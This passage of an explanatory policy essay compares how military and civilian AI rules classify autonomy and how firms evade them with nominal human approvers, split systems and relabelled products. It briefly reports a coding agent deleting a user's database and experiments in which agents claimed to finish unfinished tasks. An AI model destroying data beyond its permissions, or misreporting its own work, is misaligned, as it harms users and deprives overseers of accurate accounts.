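| Same missile sent to find any tank of one model | Missile | Autonomous | Yes |
| Drone that proposes targets and waits for a click | Operator | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Same drone with a mode that skips the click | Drone, in that mode | Autonomous | Yes |
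| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship | Gun | Autonomous | No |

Directive 3000.09 exempts the gun because people may be too slow to stop a sudden or massed attack. An operator must still be able to intervene, and the gun may select only objects as targets, not people. In 2023 the Pentagon added a similar exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The directive also does not cover autonomous cyber weapons, so an AI agent that selected and attacked computer networks would not need this review.

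### The maker's word and the battlefield

The military department that develops a weapon makes the first classification. If it skips the senior review, it must document its reasons before development and again before the weapon enters service. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise on whether a review is necessary, but only when a department asks. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

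A weapon's use in the field may also differ from its description. The Turkish company STM states that a human operator fully controls precision strikes by its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had selected targets by itself, which STM disputes. An investigator would need the drone's settings and a record of each attack to settle the matter, but an army at war is unlikely to publish them.

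Just Security warns that defence contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Sometimes that may mean calling a weapon "autonomous", even though that label could trigger two rounds of senior review. For example, an army that wants drones to keep fighting when the enemy jams their radio signals may pay more for ones described as autonomous.

The definitions in Directive 3000.09 may soon change because a 2026 White House memorandum required the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Just Security recommends clearer limits on target groups and rules for AI that plans operations before anyone aims a weapon. An AI agent might choose which area to search, which drones to send and which targets to put at the top of a commander's screen. A definition that covers only what happens after someone activates a weapon would miss most of that influence,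 even if the commander clicked on every target.

### One system, two answers

The federal "principal basis" test and the Pentagon's directive would often classify the same set-up differently:

| Rule | What the test looks at | Who answers first | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Importance of the output to a decision or action | The agency that uses the AI | Its chief AI officer, then OMB |
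| California's inventory law | Any assistance with a significant decision | The agency that uses the system | The Department of Technology, which relies on agencies' reports |
| Directive 3000.09 | The function of selecting and engaging targets | The military department that develops the weapon | A working group on request, or senior officials if the case reaches them |

Under the Pentagon's test, the drone that waits for a click is semi-autonomous because a person selects each target. Under M-25-21's "principal basis" test, it would probably be high-impact, since its proposals largely determine what that person sees and chooses. The two classifications don't conflict in law because M-25-21 exempts national security systems. If the Pentagon's test were applied to the hiring assistant, the scoring set-up would be semi-autonomous because the manager selects whom to reject. Only the set-up that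 rejects applicants by itself would fall into the more strictly regulated autonomous class.

The Pentagon's test is easier to apply from records than the principal-basis test. A log can show whether an operator designated a target before the weapon fired, but it can't directly show how much a score mattered to a manager who also read the application. However, the principal-basis test covers an operator or manager who clicks without thinking, even though a log would record that click as a human choice.

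Three senior officials review an autonomous weapon twice, using test results and legal advice, which is far more scrutiny than most entries in a civilian inventory receive. But the public can't count the weapons that departments classified as semi-autonomous to avoid that review, and M-25-21 doesn't require the Pentagon to list its individual AI uses. Civilian agencies, by contrast, must publish a summary whenever they stop classifying a listed use as high-impact, so a journalist or a rejected applicant can dispute the reason. Human Rights Watch has asked for transparent weapons reviews and limited use of waivers.

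## How firms move across the line, and which criteria would hold

Most of these rules leave the first classification to the organization that develops or uses the system. The military department that develops a weapon classifies it, vendors judge whether their hiring software is high-risk, employers judge how much a score counts, and Tesla chose the level of its own driving system. Regulators usually review these decisions later, if at all. How well a rule sorts products therefore depends on the easiest change that would take a product outside it, and on whether that change makes anyone safer.

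| Rule | Test | Who applies it first | Cheapest way out | Evidence that anyone took it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk class | Stated purpose and influence on decisions | Provider | Exclude the listed uses in every document | None yet; duties start in December 2027 |
| Compute thresholds | Operations used in training | Developer | Train a small model on a large one's outputs | Common, but apparently to cut running costs |
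| California's SB 1106 | Planning and acting without consent | Vendor | Add an approval click | None; the bill failed |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision based solely on automated processing | Firm that scores or decides | Leave the last step to someone else | SCHUFA argued that lenders decide; the EU's Court of Justice disagreed |
| California's ADMT rules | Human involvement | Business using the software | Appoint a reviewer who skims | None yet; the deadline is January 2027 |
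| Colorado's 2026 act | Material influence on a decision | Developer and deployer | For vendors, forbid the use in a policy | None yet; duties start in January 2027 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Weight of the score | Employer | Lower the weight or merge the other criteria | Few published audits, but no documented reweighting |
| Driving levels | What the maker designed the car to do | Maker | Tell the driver to watch the road | Uber failed with this in 2016; California accepts Tesla's classification |
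| ISO/IEC 22989 | Ability to change its own goals | Vendor | None needed, since almost every product is outside | Not applicable |
| US federal agencies' AI rules | Output is a principal basis for a decision | Agency | Record that it is not | Agencies decided this for 110 of 555 uses, perhaps often correctly |
| Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 | Who selects the target | Military department | Keep an operator's click | Unknown; the classifications are not public |

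The evidence is strongest for driving, because Tesla's letters to California and its advertisements are both public. The other entries in the last column have little evidence behind them, partly because several sets of duties have not yet taken effect.

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) list ways firms could practise "avoision" under the EU's AI Act, which means obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They too found little documentation of firms doing this, since the Act was new, so they draw on examples from older industries. In 2001, for example, Chrysler designed a small car so that American regulators would class it as a light truck, a category with easier environmental requirements. Such precedents make similar moves by AI firms plausible, but they can't show how common those moves are.

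### The moves that recur

Under the EU's draft guidelines and Colorado's act, a vendor can avoid most duties for a general office agent by ruling out recruitment in its documents and marketing, which costs little more than a lawyer's time. Yew and colleagues add that the EU's Act rewards vendors for not anticipating what customers might do, because a customer that finds a new high-risk use takes over the provider's duties. Nannini and colleagues doubt that a disclaimer alone would survive scrutiny if the agent's tools made the excluded use trivially easy. They advise vendors to block the use technically as well, which is prudent, but the draft guidelines don't clearly require it.

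Firms can add a nominal approver almost as easily. Yew and colleagues call such a person a human "veneer" and suggest that adding one might even take software outside the EU's definition of an AI system. That now seems unlikely, because the European Commission excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A veneer is more likely to work in California, where a reviewer who skims each application might take the whole process outside the rules.

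A firm can also split its system into parts that each fall below the legal threshold when considered alone. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm (2025)* describes a hypothetical company that replaces one high-risk decision system with a filter, a recommender, a human step and a later review. The applicants get much the same decisions as before. In a variant that Yew and colleagues call "reverse AI washing", the firm puts traditional software on top of the AI. For example, a model might sort applicants into groups A, B and C, and a fixed rule would then reject everyone in group C. The vendor would point to the fixed rule and call the product ordinary software.

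New York's employers can avoid regulation more subtly, by lowering a score's weight until another criterion counts for slightly more. Vendors may also try to get a favorable threshold written into the law. Yew and colleagues report that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed AI policies that apply only if the AI is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. If legislators adopted that word, most employers would be exempt without changing how they weight scores.

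Tesla described the same product to regulators as driver assistance and to buyers as something close to self-driving. Each description suited its audience, and for years neither audience had much reason to read what Tesla told the other.

### Selling human work as automation

Some firms overstate how autonomous their products are because investors and customers pay for autonomy. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what American companies tell investors, settled a case against Presto Automation. Presto sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders and claimed that it eliminated the need for human order-takers. The SEC found that the system needed substantial human involvement. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid no penalty, partly because of its poor finances.

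That April, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million for the app, which was supposed to complete online purchases by itself. Prosecutors alleged that its automation rate was effectively zero and that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were placing the orders by hand.

The Federal Trade Commission has also acted against claims about quality. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the agency alleged that the company never tested whether the product performed like a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

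Presto and Nate misled outsiders by passing off human work as the work of software. Firms also mislead outsiders when they have a person nominally approve decisions that software makes. American enforcement has concentrated on the first practice, since investors and customers who overpaid are obvious victims. No agency similarly protects a rejected applicant who believes that a manager read her application.

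Regulators could make more use of sales claims. The EU's AI Act already counts advertising as evidence of a product's intended purpose. An authority could go further and presume that a product is as autonomous as its most ambitious advertisement claims, unless the vendor proves otherwise. This would require few resources from the authority. Vendors would respond by moving their boldest claims from websites to private sales calls, so the presumption would work best if customers had to keep vendors' presentations and contracts.

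### A model of the firm's choice

*Strategic Classification*, a computer science paper by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), models when people change in response to a rule as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. "Contestant" reads the rule and may then spend money or effort to change those features. In the paper's example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well, and starts using the number of books at home in admissions. Parents respond by filling their attics with unread books.

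Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so he pays for a change only if it costs less than 2, the difference between them. For a firm that faces legal duties, the condition becomes:

C < D

C is the cost of the cheapest change that takes the product outside the rule, including any lost sales, and D is the cost of the duties the firm would avoid.

Hardt and colleagues point out that keeping the rule secret is unreliable, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. Legislators have to publish theirs anyway. The researchers instead design rules that anticipate how people will respond. If parents would willingly buy 50 extra books, the school could ask for 50 more than it really wants. Similarly, New York City could require an audit for any score with a weight above 10%, so that a firm couldn't avoid the audit by cutting the weight from 40% to 32%.

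Stricter thresholds can misclassify people and firms that aren't gaming the rule. A child with enough books to qualify honestly may fall short of the raised number, and an employer that barely uses its software would have to pay for an audit. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, observe that such rules can be too conservative because they treat every response as a trick, even though some people respond by improving.

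They separate the two cases by what changes. *Gaming* changes only the classification, whereas *improvement* also changes the quality that the classification is supposed to track. They measure improvement as:

I = (average quality after people respond) − (average quality before)

If I is positive, the rule encourages improvement on average. Their example is a company that prefers software engineers who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more become better engineers if contributing teaches them to program. But if good engineers simply tend to contribute more, extra contributions make applicants look better without improving their skills.

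Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that reliably encourages improvement requires solving a problem of cause and effect. A regulator therefore has to know what prevents mistaken rejections. Before a law exists, companies that require a manager's approval may well make fewer mistakes, because their only reason to add the step was caution. Once the approval earns an exemption, careless companies add it too, so it no longer indicates much about how careful a company is.

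*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically? (2018)* identifies a related limit. No reward based on a score will produce the effort a rule-maker wants if people can raise the score more by shifting that effort to another activity. If a rule counts approved applications, a person who spends six minutes reading each one can approve ten an hour, while a person who spends five seconds clicking through each one can approve 720, so the rule will lead people to click without reading.

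But Miller and colleagues show that a rule can encourage improvement without measuring the cause directly, if the easiest way to change what it measures also changes the cause. Suppose the law required the application to be open in front of the manager for six minutes, with no other work possible on that screen. The employer would pay for the same six minutes whether she read or sat idle, so she might as well read. The measure would fail if she could open fifty applications at once and leave her desk.

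### The price of a click

Suppose a larger supermarket chain receives 12,000 applications a year and uses the scoring assistant. Complying with the duties that apply to automated decisions would cost it $40,000 a year, and a reviewer costs $50 an hour.

Approving 12,000 proposals at five seconds each takes 16 hours and 40 minutes and costs about $833. Reading the applications at six minutes each takes 1,200 hours and costs $60,000.

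| The chain's choice | Cost | Outside a rule that "a person approves"? | Outside a rule that "a person examines the evidence"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the duties | $40,000 | No | No |
| Five-second approvals | $833 | Yes | No |
| Six-minute reviews | $60,000 | Yes | Yes |

If the exemption requires only that a person approves, the chain pays for the clicks and saves $39,167. The applicants lose the protection of the duties and get nothing in return. If the exemption requires a person to examine the evidence, and the authorities can enforce this, the clicks no longer qualify. Careful review costs $20,000 more than complying with the duties, so the chain complies.

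Hardly anyone would read the applications under the stricter rule either, but applicants would at least receive the notices, audits or appeals that the duties provide. Six minutes of review costs $5 per applicant, so a smaller chain with fewer than 8,000 applicants would find it cheaper to read the applications than to accept the duties. For the larger chain, the two options would cost the same if review took four minutes per application. Both options protect applicants in some way, so the regulator doesn't need to care which one a firm chooses.

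Heavier duties can backfire. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU's Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. If duties cost the chain $100,000 instead of $40,000, the stricter rule would lead the chain to pay for careful reading, but the looser rule would only make the clicks more profitable.

Enforcement is the difficult part, because the chain could click for $833 and report that it had read everything. If *p* is the chance of discovery and *F* the fine, faking the reviews is cheaper than accepting the duties as long as:

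$833 + *p* × *F* < $40,000

If the authorities catch one faker in twenty, the fine has to exceed about $783,000 to deter faking. Under New York City's hiring law, fines for a year of daily use without an audit come to at most about $547,000, though failing to notify applicants can add more. For a $547,000 fine to deter faking, the city would have to catch more than 7% of offenders, and it has hardly fined anyone. Evidence that makes faking easy to spot would deter it more than a tenfold increase in the fine.

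### The hiring assistant under each rule

The three original set-ups of the hiring assistant show where firms have the most to gain from rearranging a product. The driving levels and the Pentagon's directive don't cover hiring, so their rows apply the same reasoning by analogy.

| Rule | Summarises | Scores; manager clicks to approve | Rejects by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, draft guidelines | Depends on what the summary leaves out | High-risk | High-risk |
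| Compute thresholds | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| SB 1106, July version | Probably outside | Arguably outside | Probably covered |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably outside | Covered if the clicks are a token gesture | Covered |
| California's ADMT rules | Outside | Covered unless the review meets three conditions | Covered |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Outside if it contains no influential inference | Normally covered | Covered |
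| New York City's Local Law 144 | Probably outside | Covered if the score decides or weighs most | Covered |
| US federal agencies' AI rules | High-impact if staff rely mainly on it | Probably high-impact | High-impact |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4, but not autonomous |
| Driving levels, by analogy | Assistance | Assistance | Assistance, if the vendor tells the manager to keep watching |
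| Directive 3000.09, by analogy | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |

The laws that apply to hiring agree on how to treat software that rejects applicants by itself, but not on how to treat software that scores them. The treatment of scoring software often depends on how the manager uses the scores, which nobody can see by inspecting the software. Vendors will therefore put most of their effort into the middle column. A vendor whose product starts in the right column has a strong reason to add a click for human approval, and one whose product starts in the middle may rename its scores "summaries".

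### What users do with approval prompts

Coding agents offer some of the best data on how people use an approval step. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93% of the prompts that ask for permission to act. This isn't proof that users approve blindly, since many of those actions were surely harmless and a careful programmer who reads every command might accept just as many.

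Users also let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises a separate Anthropic study of millions of interactions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%.

*Anthropic's Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced a further step in August 2026. On several plans, a classifier now checks each action in place of the user and tries to block irreversible or destructive ones. This may well be safer than relying on a tired programmer to approve each action. But if a law classified agents by whether a human approves their actions, the new default setting would have moved the same agent into a different class.

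*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that a single product can span most of a five-level scale of autonomy. An ordinary chat is at the lowest level, while a "deep research" task in the same product can reach levels 3 to 5. On business platforms, the level can change between design and use. An employee may design an agent step by step, at level 1 or 2, and then leave it to run at levels 3 to 5 whenever an email arrives. HubSpot's agents require approval by default, but those that start automatically can work without it.

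Researchers rarely measure this kind of variation. *Defining AI Agents* finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure what an agent could do but not what its users allow it to do.

The Index also shows that outsiders can classify agents without relying on vendors' marketing. To qualify, a product had to make at least three tool calls by itself, have permission to change things on a computer, pursue a broad goal and handle varied tasks. The researchers judged the last criterion by what products did in practice, "regardless of how they are advertised". They included Claude Code, for example, although Anthropic sells it as a coding tool. Vendors had no reason to design around an academic list, but if the law used the same test, a vendor could avoid it by asking the user to click after every second tool call.

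Public documents provide only limited evidence, though. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own, and they found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Only four of the 30 agents had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. A regulator that relied on voluntary disclosure would therefore have the least information about the products it most needed to examine.

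### Permissions and reversibility

A rule could depend on which actions a system can take without approval. Access rights are easier to check than autonomy in general, because one can look up whether an account has permission to send an email. The inventory of actions that Nannini and colleagues recommend could supply the list of actions. The provider determines which EU laws apply by asking whether each tool processes personal data, works with a connected product, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector.

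Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add a useful distinction. Whether a person must approve an action depends on how the firm sets the system up, but whether anyone can undo the action depends on the action itself. An inventory of the self-acting hiring assistant could record both:

| Action | Approval needed | Can the chain undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read an application | No | Nothing to undo |
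| Score an applicant | No | Yes, until someone acts on the score |
| Book an interview | No | Yes, with another appointment |
| Send a rejection | No | Yes while the job is open, hardly afterwards |
| Delete an application | No | Only with a backup |

The law could then require approval, or some other safeguard, for actions that are hard to undo or that affect many people. A vendor could avoid this requirement by removing the agent's permission to delete files, which would be a real improvement. Jason Lemkin would have kept his database if Replit's coding agent had lacked that permission.

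Delay can also make an action easier to undo. Safin and Balta describe "write staging", in which an agent prepares a change that takes effect later. The larger supermarket chain could tell applicants that their rejection is provisional and give them a week to object before it fills the job. If 600 people objected and a reviewer spent six minutes on each, the reviews would cost $3,000, a twentieth of the cost of reading every application. But the people who object aren't always the ones the software misjudged, and the delay would achieve nothing if the chain didn't tell applicants about it.

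A criterion based on permissions leaves a large gap, so it can't replace a test of influence on decisions. Safin and Balta consider a highly autonomous agent viable if it has read-only access, since it can't alter any records. This makes sense for an agent that monitors new legislation, but a hiring assistant with the same access can still keep people from getting jobs if the manager follows its scores.

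Firms could also get around limits on scale by splitting work among several agents. If the law required approval only for agents that reject more than 100 job applicants a day, an employer could run ten copies that each reject 99. Authorities would have to count all of an employer's rejections together. Even then, a numerical limit would miss a single disastrous action, such as a wrong payment that bankrupts a small supplier.

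Inventories also go out of date, because some agents find new tools while they run and customers connect others after the sale. Nannini and colleagues point out that the number of possible action sequences grows very fast. Five tools and six steps allow up to 5^6, or 15,625, so nobody can test them all in advance. They also cite experiments in which agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. An auditor should therefore check the logs of the connected email or payment system rather than rely on the agent's own report.

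The main drawback of this criterion is that each approval interrupts someone, and vendors sell agents on the promise of fewer interruptions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on levels of autonomy adds that an agent may struggle to tell which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. A fixed list of actions that need approval is more reliable than the agent's judgement, but cruder. Firms can reduce the waiting, as Nannini and colleagues suggest, by letting an agent continue with work that doesn't depend on the action awaiting approval.

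### Reviews with planted errors

When a firm claims that a person examines the evidence, the regulator could test that person. Airports already test luggage screeners with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. An employer could likewise plant wrong recommendations among the real ones, such as a low score for a fictitious applicant with excellent qualifications.

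Suppose the supermarket chain adds 60 such cases to its 12,000. A manager who reads properly might notice 42 of them. One who always clicks "approve" notices none, and one who disagrees with a random 7% to make their record look respectable overturns about four. If the pass mark were 30, a manager disagreeing at random at that rate would almost never pass. At six minutes each, the planted cases add only $300 to the cost of careful review, plus the cost of writing them.

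The test would also let the chain find out how much care is necessary. If three minutes per application were enough to pass, the reviews would cost $30,000, less than the $40,000 cost of the duties. The chain would then prefer to pay someone to read the applications, which is what the exemption is meant to encourage.

Firms would try to make the test easier to pass. A vendor could write planted cases that look odd at a glance, or have the software mark them, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to reduce emissions when they detected a test. Someone other than the vendor and employer should write the cases and keep them secret until the results are in. That person would need access to the hiring system and would have to make sure no planted case displaced a real applicant.

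Planted errors also reveal only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. A reviewer who spots an absurdly low score may still share the software's slight bias toward one group of applicants. Individual reviewers could also be blamed unfairly for the results. Nannini and colleagues cite Fink's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures she could not realistically prevent. The employer should lose the exemption if its reviewers fail, since it decides how many applications they must read in an hour.

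None of the automated-decision laws in the table includes such a test. Colorado's act requires deployers to keep records for three years, but the examples it gives are version numbers, change logs and documents about risk reduction. An employer could comply without recording how long a reviewer spent or how often she disagreed.

### Linked systems as one system

Firms would lose most of the benefit of splitting a system into parts if regulators judged the parts together. The European Commission's draft guidelines already take this approach when the combined parts materially influence a decision. An authority would start with the outcome, such as an applicant's rejection, and trace it back through every component that contributed to it.

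Deciding where a system ends is harder. Nannini and colleagues describe an agent that hands work to three specialised agents. Together they could count as one system or four, depending on whether the firm also sells the parts separately. A vendor could therefore create more systems by listing more products. Grouping components by the decision they feed would prevent this, but it would also include firms that don't know where their software is used. In hiring, for example, it would include the company that makes the calendar software, which did nothing to influence who got an interview.

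Colorado covers a component's maker if it designed, marketed or configured the component for use in consequential decisions. It exempts the maker if someone else built the component into such a product without the maker's actual knowledge. This is fair to the calendar company, but it gives other suppliers a reason not to ask what their customers are building.

The drawback of this approach is that it requires firms to coordinate. Gardhouse and colleagues call the spread of responsibility among developers, vendors and customers a "many hands" problem, and doubt that duties to share information will solve it. In their study of HubSpot, Staufer and colleagues found that neither the platform nor its customer can fully see what the other contributed to the finished agent. If the law treats their work as a single system, it must also make one firm responsible for the whole and give that firm a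 right to the information it needs. The most sensible choice is the firm that makes the decision about the applicant.

### Coverage by default

A legislature can also cover every system used in a sensitive area and make firms prove that theirs deserves lighter treatment. US federal agencies already follow this approach for listed uses. Such a rule covers firms even if they report nothing, whereas New York's employers and California's agencies could escape notice by not reporting.

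The burden falls partly on vendors of obviously harmless products. If 700 vendors of interview schedulers and spelling checkers each spent $2,000 on an exemption, the total would be $1.4 million. A short list of automatic exemptions, like Colorado's for calculators and spam filters, avoids much of that expense. Vendors would then try to fit their products onto the list, so its entries have to describe what the software does, not what it is called.

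Paperwork can also become a formality. A law firm could sell the same ten-page justification to a hundred vendors, and an authority with six employees would never read it. Yew and colleagues recommend independent risk assessments, but they acknowledge that the EU's AI Act limits these because certifiers still have little experience. Random checks may be a more realistic start. If the authority examined 5% of exemptions thoroughly and published the results, vendors would at least have to write justifications they could defend.

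Default coverage is worth the trouble only where mistakes are serious, such as in jobs, loans and medical care. If a legislature extended it to every use of AI, the few cases that matter would be hard to find among the paperwork.

### Is a separate line necessary?

Rule-makers could avoid disputes over the line by giving tools and agents the same duties. Nannini and colleagues defend the EU's decision not to create a category for agents. They argue that an agent that screens CVs and one that summarises meetings may have identical designs, yet only the first can keep someone from getting a job. If the duties depend on that effect, a vendor gains nothing by adding a click, removing a tool or calling its product an assistant. California already takes this approach to liability, since a developer there can't defend itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

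The approach is attractive for hiring and lending, where a score can do as much damage as an automatic rejection. Its main drawback is that it doesn't reward careful review. The supermarket chain would have to spend $40,000 on meeting its duties even if it also spent $60,000 on having people read every application, and some chains would dismiss the readers. A legislature could reduce this effect by waiving particular duties, such as a second human review on appeal, for employers whose reviewers pass a test of whether they catch planted errors.

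Outside those areas, equal treatment could mean that agents face hardly any safety rules in advance. Examples could include a travel-booking agent that books the wrong flights or a coding agent that deletes a customer's records, since neither decides whether someone gets a job or loan. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent that is neither high-risk nor part of a physical product probably falls outside the EU's general product safety law. The Cyber Resilience Act covers such software, but its essential requirements concern cybersecurity, not the harm an agent might do in normal operation.

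Rules for particular actions could fill that gap without a definition of an agent. Regulators could require spending limits on any software that can make payments and backups of any business records that software can delete. Such rules would also apply to a simple script, which can erase a database as completely as an agent can.

The difference between helping and acting would still matter when a firm chose its safeguards. Nannini and colleagues note that checking an agent's work afterwards may be too late if the action is irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable. For example, a manager who reviews the work on Monday can still ignore a bad score, but she can't recall a payment the agent sent on Saturday.
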